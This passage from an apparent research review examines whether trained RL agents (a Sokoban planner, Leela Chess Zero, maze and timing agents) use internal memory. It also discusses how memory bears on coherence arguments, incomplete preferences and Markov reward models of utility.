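If researchers found a number that seemed to represent the value of filling a particular target, they could test that interpretation by changing the number. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discounting, raising it by 1 should make the agent accept up to about ten extra steps to fill the target. Lowering it far enough should make the agent leave the target empty. These changes should have the same effects on levels that weren't used to find the number.

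No known part of the network has passed a test like this. Path channels affect the agent's choices, but they encode which way to push a box, and changing them redirects the box without changing the agent's goal. The critic's estimate is closer in content to a utility, but the network chooses its moves through a separate output. The channels that mark targets may be the nearest thing to a stored goal, since paths grow backward from the targets, but there is no evidence that they encode how much filling one target is worth compared with filling another or with the steps it takes.

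## Agents built without memory

Most of the networks described so far have a recurrent state, but that state may not explain everything they do. Agents that keep no internal state from one step to the next are a useful check. If a memoryless agent shows some sign of planning or memory, the same sign in another agent doesn't prove that it has internal state.

### A Sokoban network that plans afresh at every step

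Taufeeque and colleagues trained a memoryless agent alongside their DRC. At each step it processes the board, picks a move and carries nothing over to the next step. The agent is a ResNet, a network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. It has nine blocks and 3.07 million weights, compared with the DRC's 1.29 million, and it trained for the same 2 billion steps.

A probe that read all the ResNet's layers at once predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%. The DRC's probe reached 86.4%, though on harder levels. The ResNet's probe also predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A network can therefore work out a plan that reaches dozens of steps ahead and discard it as soon as it has moved. The best single-layer probe reached 63.9%, so different layers probably work out different parts of the plan.

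Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Memory is not one of these conditions. There is good evidence that the ResNet meets the first condition but not that it meets the other two, because Taufeeque and colleagues report probe scores for the network but no interventions.

An agent's score on the game doesn't show whether it has memory either. Taufeeque and colleagues' small one-layer DRC has memory, but it did worse than the ResNet on both of the usual measures. It solved fewer medium-difficulty levels, and its plans were harder to decode, with an F1 score of 72.3%. Only its response to waiting showed that it had memory. When the researchers made it wait at the start, it solved more levels, and more than 60% of its early pacing disappeared. Waiting can't help the ResNet, because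 the same board always produces the same activations.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. The network takes in a position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for every legal move. This version had learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version. A slightly smaller Leela network, playing without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

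Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They discarded those that a much weaker network could solve, those that Leela got wrong, and some where the opponent's reply wasn't obvious. That left about 22,500. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third.

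Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to test whether the third move affects the choice of the first. The researchers changed the position slightly so that the right first move no longer worked. They ran Leela on the changed position and copied the resulting activations, one square at a time, into its run on the original. If Leela ignored the third move, the square where that move would land should matter no more than most others. In layer 10, replacing the activations on that square reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, which excluded the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had changed, averaged only 0.55.

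Part of the information travels back to the first move through a single connection. Leela uses attention, so each square can draw on information from other squares. Jenner and colleagues picked one attention weight, out of about 1.5 million, that links the landing squares of the third and first moves. When they set it to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

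Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the fifth move also matters in many puzzles, with weaker signs that the seventh does. Leela also considers alternatives. Disturbing the squares involved in one line of play often made it switch to another. The results varied a lot by puzzle type, and in some types no single attention component had much effect.

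Leela does all its looking ahead within one step. After the opponent replies, Leela receives the new position and looks ahead again from scratch. It can still carry out a long combination, because the best continuation usually stays the best after each expected reply. Raiman and colleagues took consistent play over many moves as a sign of stored plans in OpenAI Five, but an agent can also play consistently by finding the same plan again at every step.

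Leela doesn't always follow a good plan it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and a probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The right solution usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela replaced it with a quiet move.

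Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a bias towards safe play. When they changed the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved. The bias is therefore harmful in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice, but may well be sensible in ordinary games.

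This matters for utility models because Leela has a separate output that estimates its chance of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles where Leela dropped the right move, this output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Leela's choices therefore don't always maximise its own estimated chance of winning, and memory can't explain the discrepancy. An observer might describe this as a preference for safe play, but the preference would depend on the position and not on what happened earlier in the game.

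### Changing a goal inside a maze-solving network

Representing a goal doesn't require memory either. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network without recurrence that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, they found several channels that track where the cheese is.

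These channels were tested by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the mouse behaved as before. If the cheese was in a different place, the network acted as if it had moved to its location in the second maze. The mouse went to that location if it was near where the cheese had been in training, and ignored it if it was far away.

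The network computes the position of the cheese again from every image, so if the researchers stopped replacing the activations, it would represent the real position again on the next step. The experiment therefore does not change a goal that the agent keeps in memory. In the DRC's level with two equal paths, by contrast, an intervention on the first step alone still affected the agent's choice three steps later. An effect that outlasts the intervention is evidence of internal state if the agent's observations are the same with and without it.

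The mouse's interest in cheese varies with where the cheese currently appears to be, so this variation isn't evidence of path-dependent preferences. To find path dependence, you would have to show the network the same maze after two different histories, and a memoryless network would respond the same way both times.

### Telling the time without an internal clock

Agents without internal state can still use information about the past if they store it somewhere they can observe. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) describes a task that seems to need a clock. The agent controls where it looks on a screen. A red cue flashes, followed by a yellow one after a delay of 10 to 100 frames, or about 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. The agent must then wait equally long before looking at a target. It gets a reward if its wait is close enough to the delay.

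The experiment compared two agents that differed only in one component of 128 units, which was an LSTM in one agent and an ordinary memoryless network in the other. The LSTM agent was almost perfectly accurate, even for delays that were not in its training. Activity in its memory cells rose between the two cues and then fell back over about the same length of time. The LSTM agent kept its gaze near the centre of the screen while it measured the delay.

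The memoryless agent also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately, and it did worse on new delays. After the red cue, its gaze moved along a fixed path. When the yellow cue appeared, its gaze switched to another path that led to the target, and the full route was longer when the delay was longer. Its gaze served as a clock because where it was looking depended on how much time had passed.

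Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy". Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment, such as the scent trails that ants follow, and here the agent coordinates with itself. An agent uses the same method when it follows a different wall after each cue in a wide T-maze. Using this method puts the agent outside the scope of Nayebi's memory theorem.

Information about the elapsed time was on the screen, but a researcher could easily mistake this agent for one with an internal clock. Its activations differed with the length of the delay, so a probe might well decode elapsed time from them. The usual baseline, a probe on the raw observation, would help to reveal the mistake.

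Like people and monkeys, the agent waited too long after the shortest delays and not long enough after the longest, and its timing varied more for longer delays. A standard model of human timing fitted this behaviour fairly well. The model assumes that a person makes a noisy measurement of the delay and then adjusts it towards the delays they have learned to expect. The agent could not store such a measurement internally between steps, which shows that a model can fit an agent's behaviour without describing what is inside the agent.

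An agent can also use a memory that training hasn't shaped. In another version, Deverett and colleagues left the LSTM's weights at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network. This agent did as well as the one with a trained LSTM, so the rest of the network had learned to use whatever information about the past the random LSTM kept.

A different task gives an agent much less opportunity to use an external clock. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), an agent watches a video one frame at a time. At each frame, it can either mark the end of an interval and go on to the next frame, or just go on. The correct interval is two to five steps, depending on the agent. Some agents trained on a blank video, where every frame looks the same and neither action changes what comes next. An agent that reliably marked every fourth frame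 of such a video would have to keep count internally.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary reward training is badly suited to teaching agents to use their surroundings like this. Writing a note earns no immediate reward, so the agent has difficulty learning that the note helped later. Deverett and colleagues' memoryless agent shows that reward training can succeed anyway, at least over intervals of a second or two. Its slower learning and lower accuracy are consistent with the difficulty Harutyunyan and colleagues describe, but its lack of internal memory could also explain them.

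### Trails, landmarks and the size of an agent

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) try to make the idea of external memory precise. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded corner in a book must have seen that page unfolded before.

They prove that artifacts shorten the history an agent has to represent. Let H be a history that contains an artifact, and let H′ be the same history without the earlier observation that the artifact reveals. The information that H carries about the next observation splits into two parts:

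I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₜ₋ₖ | H′)

The second part is what the deleted observation, Oₜ₋ₖ, would add to H′. This part is zero because H′ includes the artifact, which reveals the deleted observation. The shorter history is therefore just as good for predicting what comes next.

The proof assumes that the artifact reveals what the agent observed at one particular earlier step. Many everyday reminders reveal less. A folded page corner, for example, shows where the reader stopped but not when. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent will learn to use artifacts. Martin and colleagues tested that separately.

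The agents had to find a goal in a grid of 13 × 13 squares. Each square had its own pattern of black and white pixels, and the full view covered the 3 × 3 squares around the agent, or 24 × 24 pixels. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start. In some runs, the shortest path to the goal was visible on the ground, and in others, the agent left a trail that gradually faded.

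The simplest agents scored each action by adding up weighted pixels. They had between 16 and 576 weights per action, and the smaller ones saw only the middle of the full view. The table shows how many times the agents reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs.

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent's own trail visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
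| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

Martin and colleagues count a path as external memory when a smaller agent with the path does better than a larger agent without one. They checked this with a one-sided statistical test at the 5% level. An agent with 16 weights and the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path.

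The effect was much smaller for agents that used neural networks, which had two or three layers of 4 to 32 units each. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer reached the goal 4,313 times with the path visible, and one with 32 units per layer reached it 4,179 times without the path. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 146.

The experimenters drew the shortest path, so it works more like a signpost and doesn't record anything the agent did. Random paths and geometric landmarks also helped some of the simple agents, perhaps by making places easier to tell apart.

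The agent's own trail is a better test of memory, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did significantly better than an agent with 400 weights and no trail. But the 400-weight agent was a weak baseline, since the 256-weight agent beat it even without using a trail. The 576-weight agent without a trail also did slightly better than the 256-weight agent with one.

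None of these agents had internal state, with or without a path, because each chose its action from the present observation alone. Martin and colleagues measure an agent's "capacity" by its number of learned parameters. In slides of the same title for a May 2026 symposium, Martin writes, "When we say memory, we mean capacity," but learned parameters are not internal state. The pixel patterns already distinguish the squares, so an agent that can read them doesn't need to remember where it has been. The experiments show that a visible path can make up for fewer parameters, but not how much internal state it could replace.

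External traces can also make an agent's preferences depend on its past. Suppose that an agent in the maze with the red and blue blocks walks along the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other. It could then accept a longer walk to reach red whenever it arrives on the left, and a longer walk to reach blue whenever it arrives on the right. Its preference between the blocks would depend on which cue it had seen, even though it remembered nothing. So to rule out path-dependent preferences, you would have to show that the agent has no internal state and also check that its past has left no trace in what it observes.

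### Removing memory from agents that have it

You can also remove information about the past from an agent that normally receives it. The original Leela network receives the last eight board positions, although the present position is nearly always enough to choose a good move. Jenner and colleagues replaced the earlier positions with blanks, copies of the present position or an invented history. This usually made little difference to Leela's output, but in some positions it made a large one, for reasons they couldn't explain.

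The researchers then trained Leela a little further so that it would behave the same with or without the earlier positions. The new version was as strong as the original, both on puzzles and in games between the two. Replacing the history had shown that the original's moves sometimes depended on earlier positions, but Leela could play just as well without that dependence.

The Sokoban results show how much these two kinds of test can differ. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes an ablation that erased what the DRC's path channels had built up over earlier steps. The table compares the result with the ResNet's performance on medium-difficulty levels.

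| Agent | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| DRC with its memory intact | 76.6% |
| ResNet, trained without memory | 59.4% |
| DRC with older contents of its path channels erased | about 32% |

Removing the DRC's memory lowered its score by about 45 percentage points, but the ResNet, which never had any memory, scored only about 17 points below the intact DRC. The ablation had the larger effect because the DRC had learned to rely on its memory more than the game requires. The ResNet had learned to do all its planning within a single step.

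Comparing the DRC with the ResNet gives a better estimate of what memory adds, but the two networks also differ in size and design. The gap also depends on how long they train. After 100 million steps, the DRC solved 47.9% of these levels and the ResNet 18.6%, a gap of about 29 points. Some of the DRC's advantage is therefore that it learns faster, and the gap might have narrowed further with more training.

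The case for memory is stronger when both kinds of test support it. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents, for example, did worse both with their memory cut off and after training with a shortened memory. Even then, the tests show only that these agents and training methods benefited from memory. Showing that no memoryless agent could do as well requires a proof like the one for the T-maze.

On the easiest Sokoban levels, the ResNet solved 97.9% and the DRC 99.3%, so an agent can do very well on them without memory. This small difference doesn't show that the DRC ignores its memory on those levels, since it may do its planning over several steps while the ResNet does the same planning in one.

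## Which utility models internal state rules out

The blind navigators, the successful T-maze agents and the DRC all act on information from earlier steps, so none of them is a memoryless utility maximiser. They might still be utility maximisers of some other kind. Many people expect any capable agent to maximise some utility function, arguing that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will eventually waste something it values.

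### Coherence arguments

Suppose an agent prefers a red block to a blue one, blue to green, and green to red, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with the red block. A trader offers it green for red, then blue for green, then red for blue, and collects a penny each time. The agent ends up with the red block again and three pennies fewer. No utility function fits this agent, because the numbers would have to satisfy

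u(red) > u(blue) > u(green) > u(red)

Philosophers call this a money pump, and arguments that use such losses to support utility maximisation are called coherence arguments. More generally, these arguments concern dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Capable agents supposedly avoid dominated strategies, and so act as if they had a utility function.

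This argument assumes that the agent cares about what it ends up with. An agent that enjoyed trading for its own sake would not have wasted the pennies it paid. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) makes the assumption explicit by considering only how an agent values the state of the world at a final time, in an environment with no randomness.

An agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid every cycle and still have no utility function. Wentworth's earlier argument relied on this fact, and that argument is probably the best-known reason for thinking that internal state and utility functions conflict.

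### Hidden state and committees

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain, and likes pizza with both toppings best. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it prefers whichever it already has. It therefore refuses to swap one for the other, and no series of trades can bring it back to a pizza it gave up.

If one topping had higher utility than the other, the agent would accept one of the two swaps. If they had equal utility, it would be willing to swap back and forth for free. You could number the pizzas so that every preference points to a higher number, such as plain 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. Giving mushroom 1 and pepperoni 2 would work equally well, but neither numbering represents the agent's refusal to swap.

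A committee with veto powers does capture it. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, which gives each pizza a pair of utilities:

plain (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), both (1, 1)

The committee accepts a swap from A to B only if

uᵢ(B) ≥ uᵢ(A) for every member i

Swapping pepperoni for mushroom would lower the first member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes the swap. Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles can be represented by some committee of this kind, as long as the number of options is finite.

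Internal state explains path-dependent preferences. Wentworth calls it "hidden state", meaning variables inside the system that can change in response to its choices. The main example is a financial market. Each trader may have a utility function, but the market's behaviour depends on how wealth is divided among the traders, which depends on what happened earlier. Two markets can hold different portfolios at identical prices because different traders got rich earlier. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent.

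A simpler example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No ranking of the two cities fits both cases. Wentworth splits a state in two whenever later preferences depend on how the system got there, and repeats this until they no longer do. "New York" becomes "New York, from DC" and "New York, from Philadelphia", which look the same from outside. The traveller has no preference between these two, since there is no way to go from one to the other.

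A committee of two can then represent the traveller:

| Full state | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, from DC | 1 | 3 |
| New York, from DC | 2 | 4 |
| New York, from Philadelphia | 3 | 1 |
| Boston, from Philadelphia | 4 | 2 |

Both members approve of going from Boston to New York in the DC case and from New York to Boston in the Philadelphia case. They disagree about every move between the two cases.

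In this example, though, a single utility function over the split states predicts everything the committee does. A function that assigns 1 to the preferred city and 0 to the other in each case gets the traveller's choices right. The two models would make different predictions only if someone could offer to change where the traveller had come from. The example does rule out a utility function over cities alone.

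Wentworth's argument also doesn't show that every agent with internal state must be modeled as a committee. The wealth distribution in a market determines whose preferences count, whereas the cue an agent stores in a T-maze only indicates where the goal is.

Wentworth also leaves out uncertainty. The obvious extension would be a committee whose members each maximise expected utility, but *Why Subagents?* describes this as a conjecture and a wide-open problem. Most of the agents in the experiments above act under uncertainty, which seriously limits how far the argument applies to them.

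### Can a committee do better by signing a contract?

Four years later, Wentworth changed position. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies after all. John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to swap it for another. Either can veto a swap. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
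| Cheese only | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Before the offers start, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his veto on going from anchovy to pepperoni. One of these swaps might come up more often than the other, which would be unfair to one of them, so each promise takes effect only with a certain probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If 10 percentage points of probability move from mushroom to pepperoni, each of them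 gains 0.1 in expected utility.

When both promises take effect, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees have an incentive to become a single utility maximiser.

The trick works only when there are two options A and B, with B preferred, and a third option C that the committee ranks against neither. Wentworth's original pizza agent doesn't fit this pattern, because its only missing comparison is between pepperoni and mushroom. According to the 2023 argument, a utility function that gives the two toppings equal numbers describes that agent well enough, provided the agent needs some small incentive to swap between equals.

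The traveller fits the pattern, but a contract would not help, because any improvement would require moves between "from DC" and "from Philadelphia", and no such moves exist. Contracts are therefore a bigger problem for the market example, where traders can agree in advance to shift wealth among themselves, than for preferences that depend on the past, which nobody can change.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their argument. John and David ignore the future whenever they consider a swap, but they sign the contract only for its future benefits. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could be realistic if something else, such as a designer or the training process, sets the preferences beforehand. John and David also need to agree on which offers are likely.

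For a trained agent, training would do what the contract does. But reward can only push an agent to fill in a missing preference if lacking that preference reduces its reward. If an agent gets the same reward for a red block and a blue one, the reward doesn't determine how the agent ranks them or prevent the ranking from varying with a cue.

### Incomplete preferences without waste

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects to the whole approach and finds that none of the theorems people cite for it shows what they need. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness and does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it too assumes complete preferences. Money pumps depend instead on assumptions about how an agent chooses,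 one of which Thornley doubts.

To see which utility models internal state rules out, we need to distinguish indifference from a gap in an agent's preferences. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. If it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either side still doesn't give it one, it has a gap.

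The money pump for gaps uses an option A, a slightly worse version A⁻, and an option B that the agent doesn't rank against either. The agent may swap A for B, because it doesn't prefer A. It may then swap B for A⁻, because it doesn't prefer B, and so end up with something worse than A. Thornley points out that nothing forces the agent to make either swap. It can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

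This policy requires memory. When the agent holds B and someone offers it A⁻, it must refuse if it gave up A earlier, but it may accept if it never had the chance to take A. Its preferences are the same in both cases. An observer who sees it refuse might think it has come to prefer B to A⁻, and would have to test it without the earlier offer to find out that it hasn't.

Wentworth's committee avoids the money pump without remembering anything, because it would never have given up A. But it also misses gains like the one from mushroom to pepperoni. Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both problems if it plans ahead.

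Petersen's agent first narrows the plans still open to it to those it finds acceptable. It then drops any that were worse than another acceptable plan when judged from an earlier point, and picks any plan that remains. Its preferences may be incomplete, but they must not contain a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Petersen shows that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This also holds under uncertainty for agents that plan by working backwards from the end.

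If this agent had mushroom pizza and knew that offers of anchovy and then pepperoni were coming, it would not stay with mushroom. It might stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, since it has no preference between them. It needs no contract to avoid mushroom, and the preferential gap between anchovy and pepperoni remains.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule just completes the agent's preferences at the first step, when the agent settles on a plan. Petersen answers that choosing something doesn't mean preferring it. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. An observer can then predict that it will eat, but going to the water would have been just as acceptable to the mule.

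Petersen also considers agents that face options they had never thought of. In the cases Petersen analyses, the agent's choices come to imitate complete preferences more than they did at the start only if new options appear, and the number of mutually incomparable options limits the increase.

Petersen's proof is about an ideal agent that follows a specific rule, and no training process guarantees that rule. But the proof does show that you can't infer that an agent has a utility function over outcomes just because it wastes nothing. Finding out whether a particular trained agent has one takes experiments, and the answer depends on what the utility function is allowed to take into account.

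### Sorting the models

Let h be the agent's history and o its present observation. A memoryless policy satisfies

P(a given h) = P(a given o)

for every action a. To refute it, you need two histories that end in the same observation and lead to different action probabilities. A single pair is enough, as long as the difference is real and not sampling noise. Information that the agent carries but never uses refutes nothing.

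Expected-utility maximisation with a belief state is much harder to refute. The agent picks the plan π with the highest value of

Σₓ P(x given h, π) × u(x)

where x ranges over outcomes. The history affects the probabilities, and the utilities stay fixed. When the T-maze agent goes north in one episode and south in the next, only P has changed. A model like this predicts that a good agent will use memory whenever the environment hides something important, so finding internal state is no evidence against it.

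The formula also says what would count against it. The function u depends on the outcome x and not on h, so the model fails if the agent's ranking of the same outcomes changes with its history while their probabilities stay the same. In the maze with the red and blue blocks, suppose that each step costs the agent 0.1 and that it will walk five extra steps to reach red after the first cue, or blue after the second. Then we need

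u(red) − u(blue) ≥ 0.5 after the first cue

u(blue) − u(red) ≥ 0.5 after the second cue

and no fixed pair of numbers satisfies both. A utility function over external outcomes alone is ruled out, though only because the cue changed what the agent prefers.

Wentworth's method of splitting states can repair the model by replacing u(x) with u(x, m), where m records which cue the agent saw. This is still a utility function, and it remains useful because m has only two values. Someone who worked it out from ten episodes could use it to predict the eleventh.

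If m can be the entire history, however, the model fits everything. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction:

u(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent earns 1 at every step for doing what it does, and less for doing anything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which also maximises some utility function.

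In the T-maze, the agent can turn either way at the junction after each of two cues, which makes four deterministic policies. An agent that strictly prefers reaching the goal must use one particular policy, and an agent that strictly prefers missing it must use the opposite one. A fixed utility over "reaches the goal" and "misses the goal" therefore can't describe an agent that always turns north, unless the agent is indifferent between the two. Shah's construction fits all four policies equally well, but you can write down the function only after you have seen what the agent does, so it can't predict which policy the agent will use.

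Shah concludes that being an expected-utility maximiser, in this very broad sense, doesn't make an agent goal-directed. AI Impacts accepts the construction but argues that coherence still puts pressure on agents to become goal-directed. A reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but suggests considering when a utility model is worth using. An agent whose behaviour is easier to describe with a utility function than with a list of its actions will usually seem goal-directed.

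That seems the right standard for models with memory too. A utility function makes predictions if it depends on one remembered bit, but not if it depends on every detail of the past. Most interesting cases will be in between, so it matters how much of the history a model uses and whether its author chose the function before seeing the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### What step-by-step reward can't express

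Reinforcement learning normally uses a narrower kind of utility function, the discounted sum of rewards. A reward is Markov if it depends only on what is happening at that step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three types of task that a designer might want to express with such rewards: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each type, the paper proves that some tasks have no matching Markov reward function.

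One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Going east everywhere or north everywhere is acceptable, but switching between them is not. A reward function would have to make the four single-direction policies better than all others.

The reason is easier to see in a smaller example. An agent passes through two states in a fixed order and picks action 1 or 2 in each. The task is to use each action once. Write V(1, 2) for the value of choosing 1 and then 2. Since the rewards simply add up,

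V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

If the two acceptable policies both have the highest possible value V, the left side is 2V. The values of the two unacceptable policies must then also add up to 2V, and since neither can exceed V, both policies are optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that under a Markov reward, every state has a set of optimal actions, and any policy that always picks from those sets is optimal. For example, if going east and going north are both optimal in every state, any policy that mixes the two is also optimal.

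Such failures are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward function. They also found an efficient procedure that either produces a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

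Relaxing the form of the reward removes the problem. In the grid example, you can add the previous direction to the state, as in Wentworth's state splitting, and penalize changes of direction. Abel and colleagues use a similar example, in which the agent may go around a grid in either direction, and whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going.

Several rewards used together can also express what a single reward can't, as in Wentworth's committee. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several dimensions can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the two-state example, one dimension could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2, and a policy would be acceptable if both counts were at least 1.

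An agent trained on ordinary reward can still learn to keep going in one direction. An agent that always goes east is memoryless, and a reward for going east explains its behavior perfectly. It would be evidence against a Markov reward if an agent picked different directions in different episodes and then stuck to its choice, even when that took extra steps. Such an agent would need to remember its direction unless it could infer the direction from its position.

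### Combining objectives with different time preferences

Even when each objective has an ordinary reward function, their combination may not. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent cares about future work much more than about future play. Adding the two discounted sums gives:

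| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But an agent with no memory faces the same choice tomorrow, plays again, and puts off work forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that some memoryless policy is always optimal in a fully observed environment, because that theorem assumes a single sum of Markov rewards and this agent has two sums with different discount factors. Pitis proves more generally that if objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov reward can combine them while satisfying a few natural conditions, including that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match its preferences tomorrow.

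The solution is to let the agent remember one number for each objective. After each step, it multiplies the objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one step, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from now on is then worth

0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70

while playing once more and then working is worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68

so the agent starts work as planned. With fixed discount factors like these, the only thing it has to keep track of is how many steps have passed.

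An observer would see the agent's preferences change with its past. On the first day the agent ranks "play, then work forever" above "work forever", and on the second day it reverses the ranking, although nothing in its surroundings has changed. But if we give the outcomes dates, so that playing on Monday differs from playing on Tuesday, a single ranking of complete schedules covers both days. Whether preferences count as path-dependent can therefore depend on how finely we describe the outcomes.

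Most agents in earlier sections trained on one reward signal with one discount factor, so Pitis's theorem gives no particular reason to expect this kind of memory in them.

### A Sokoban agent committed to one route

In the Sokoban level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down first or right first, the DRC chooses "down" and stores that choice. In another level, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote one of two equal paths into the network on the first step. The agent stayed on that path even after the board was the same as in the unaltered run.

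The same board led to different moves, which refutes the memoryless policy, at least for that level, but not a fixed utility over outcomes. Both routes solve the level in the same number of steps, so a fixed function assigns them the same utility, and maximising it permits either one. Here a stored plan breaks the tie, so the agent, like Petersen's mule, has chosen one route without necessarily preferring it.

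Textbook expected-utility maximisation has no role for a stored plan like this, because an ideal agent could work out the best plan again at every step. For a real network, keeping the plan saves computation. The stored plan therefore shows that the textbook model is incomplete as an account of how the agent decides, but it does not affect the model's account of the agent's preferences.

Progress along the route can also look like a growing preference for it. Once the agent has pushed the box down, going back may take extra steps or be impossible, so finishing the same route is better. The current board is enough to explain this without memory, so a fair test has to compare the agent on the same board after different histories.

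Thornley's sweetening test suggests a way to tell whether the agent's plan only breaks ties or makes its choices path-dependent. An experimenter could change the level so that one route is two steps shorter, which makes it worth 0.2 more at 0.1 per step, ignoring discounting. They could then write "down" into the network in some runs and "right" in others. If the agent takes the shorter route every time, the plan was only breaking a tie. If it takes the longer route every time, it may be bad at finding the shorter one. If it keeps whichever route it started with, even when that route is worse, that would suggest path-dependence.

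Even then, the agent might be following an outdated plan that it hasn't had time to revise, rather than a route it has come to prefer. Giving it some idle steps to compute would help to separate the two explanations, because it should then switch if its plan was outdated but not if it prefers its route.

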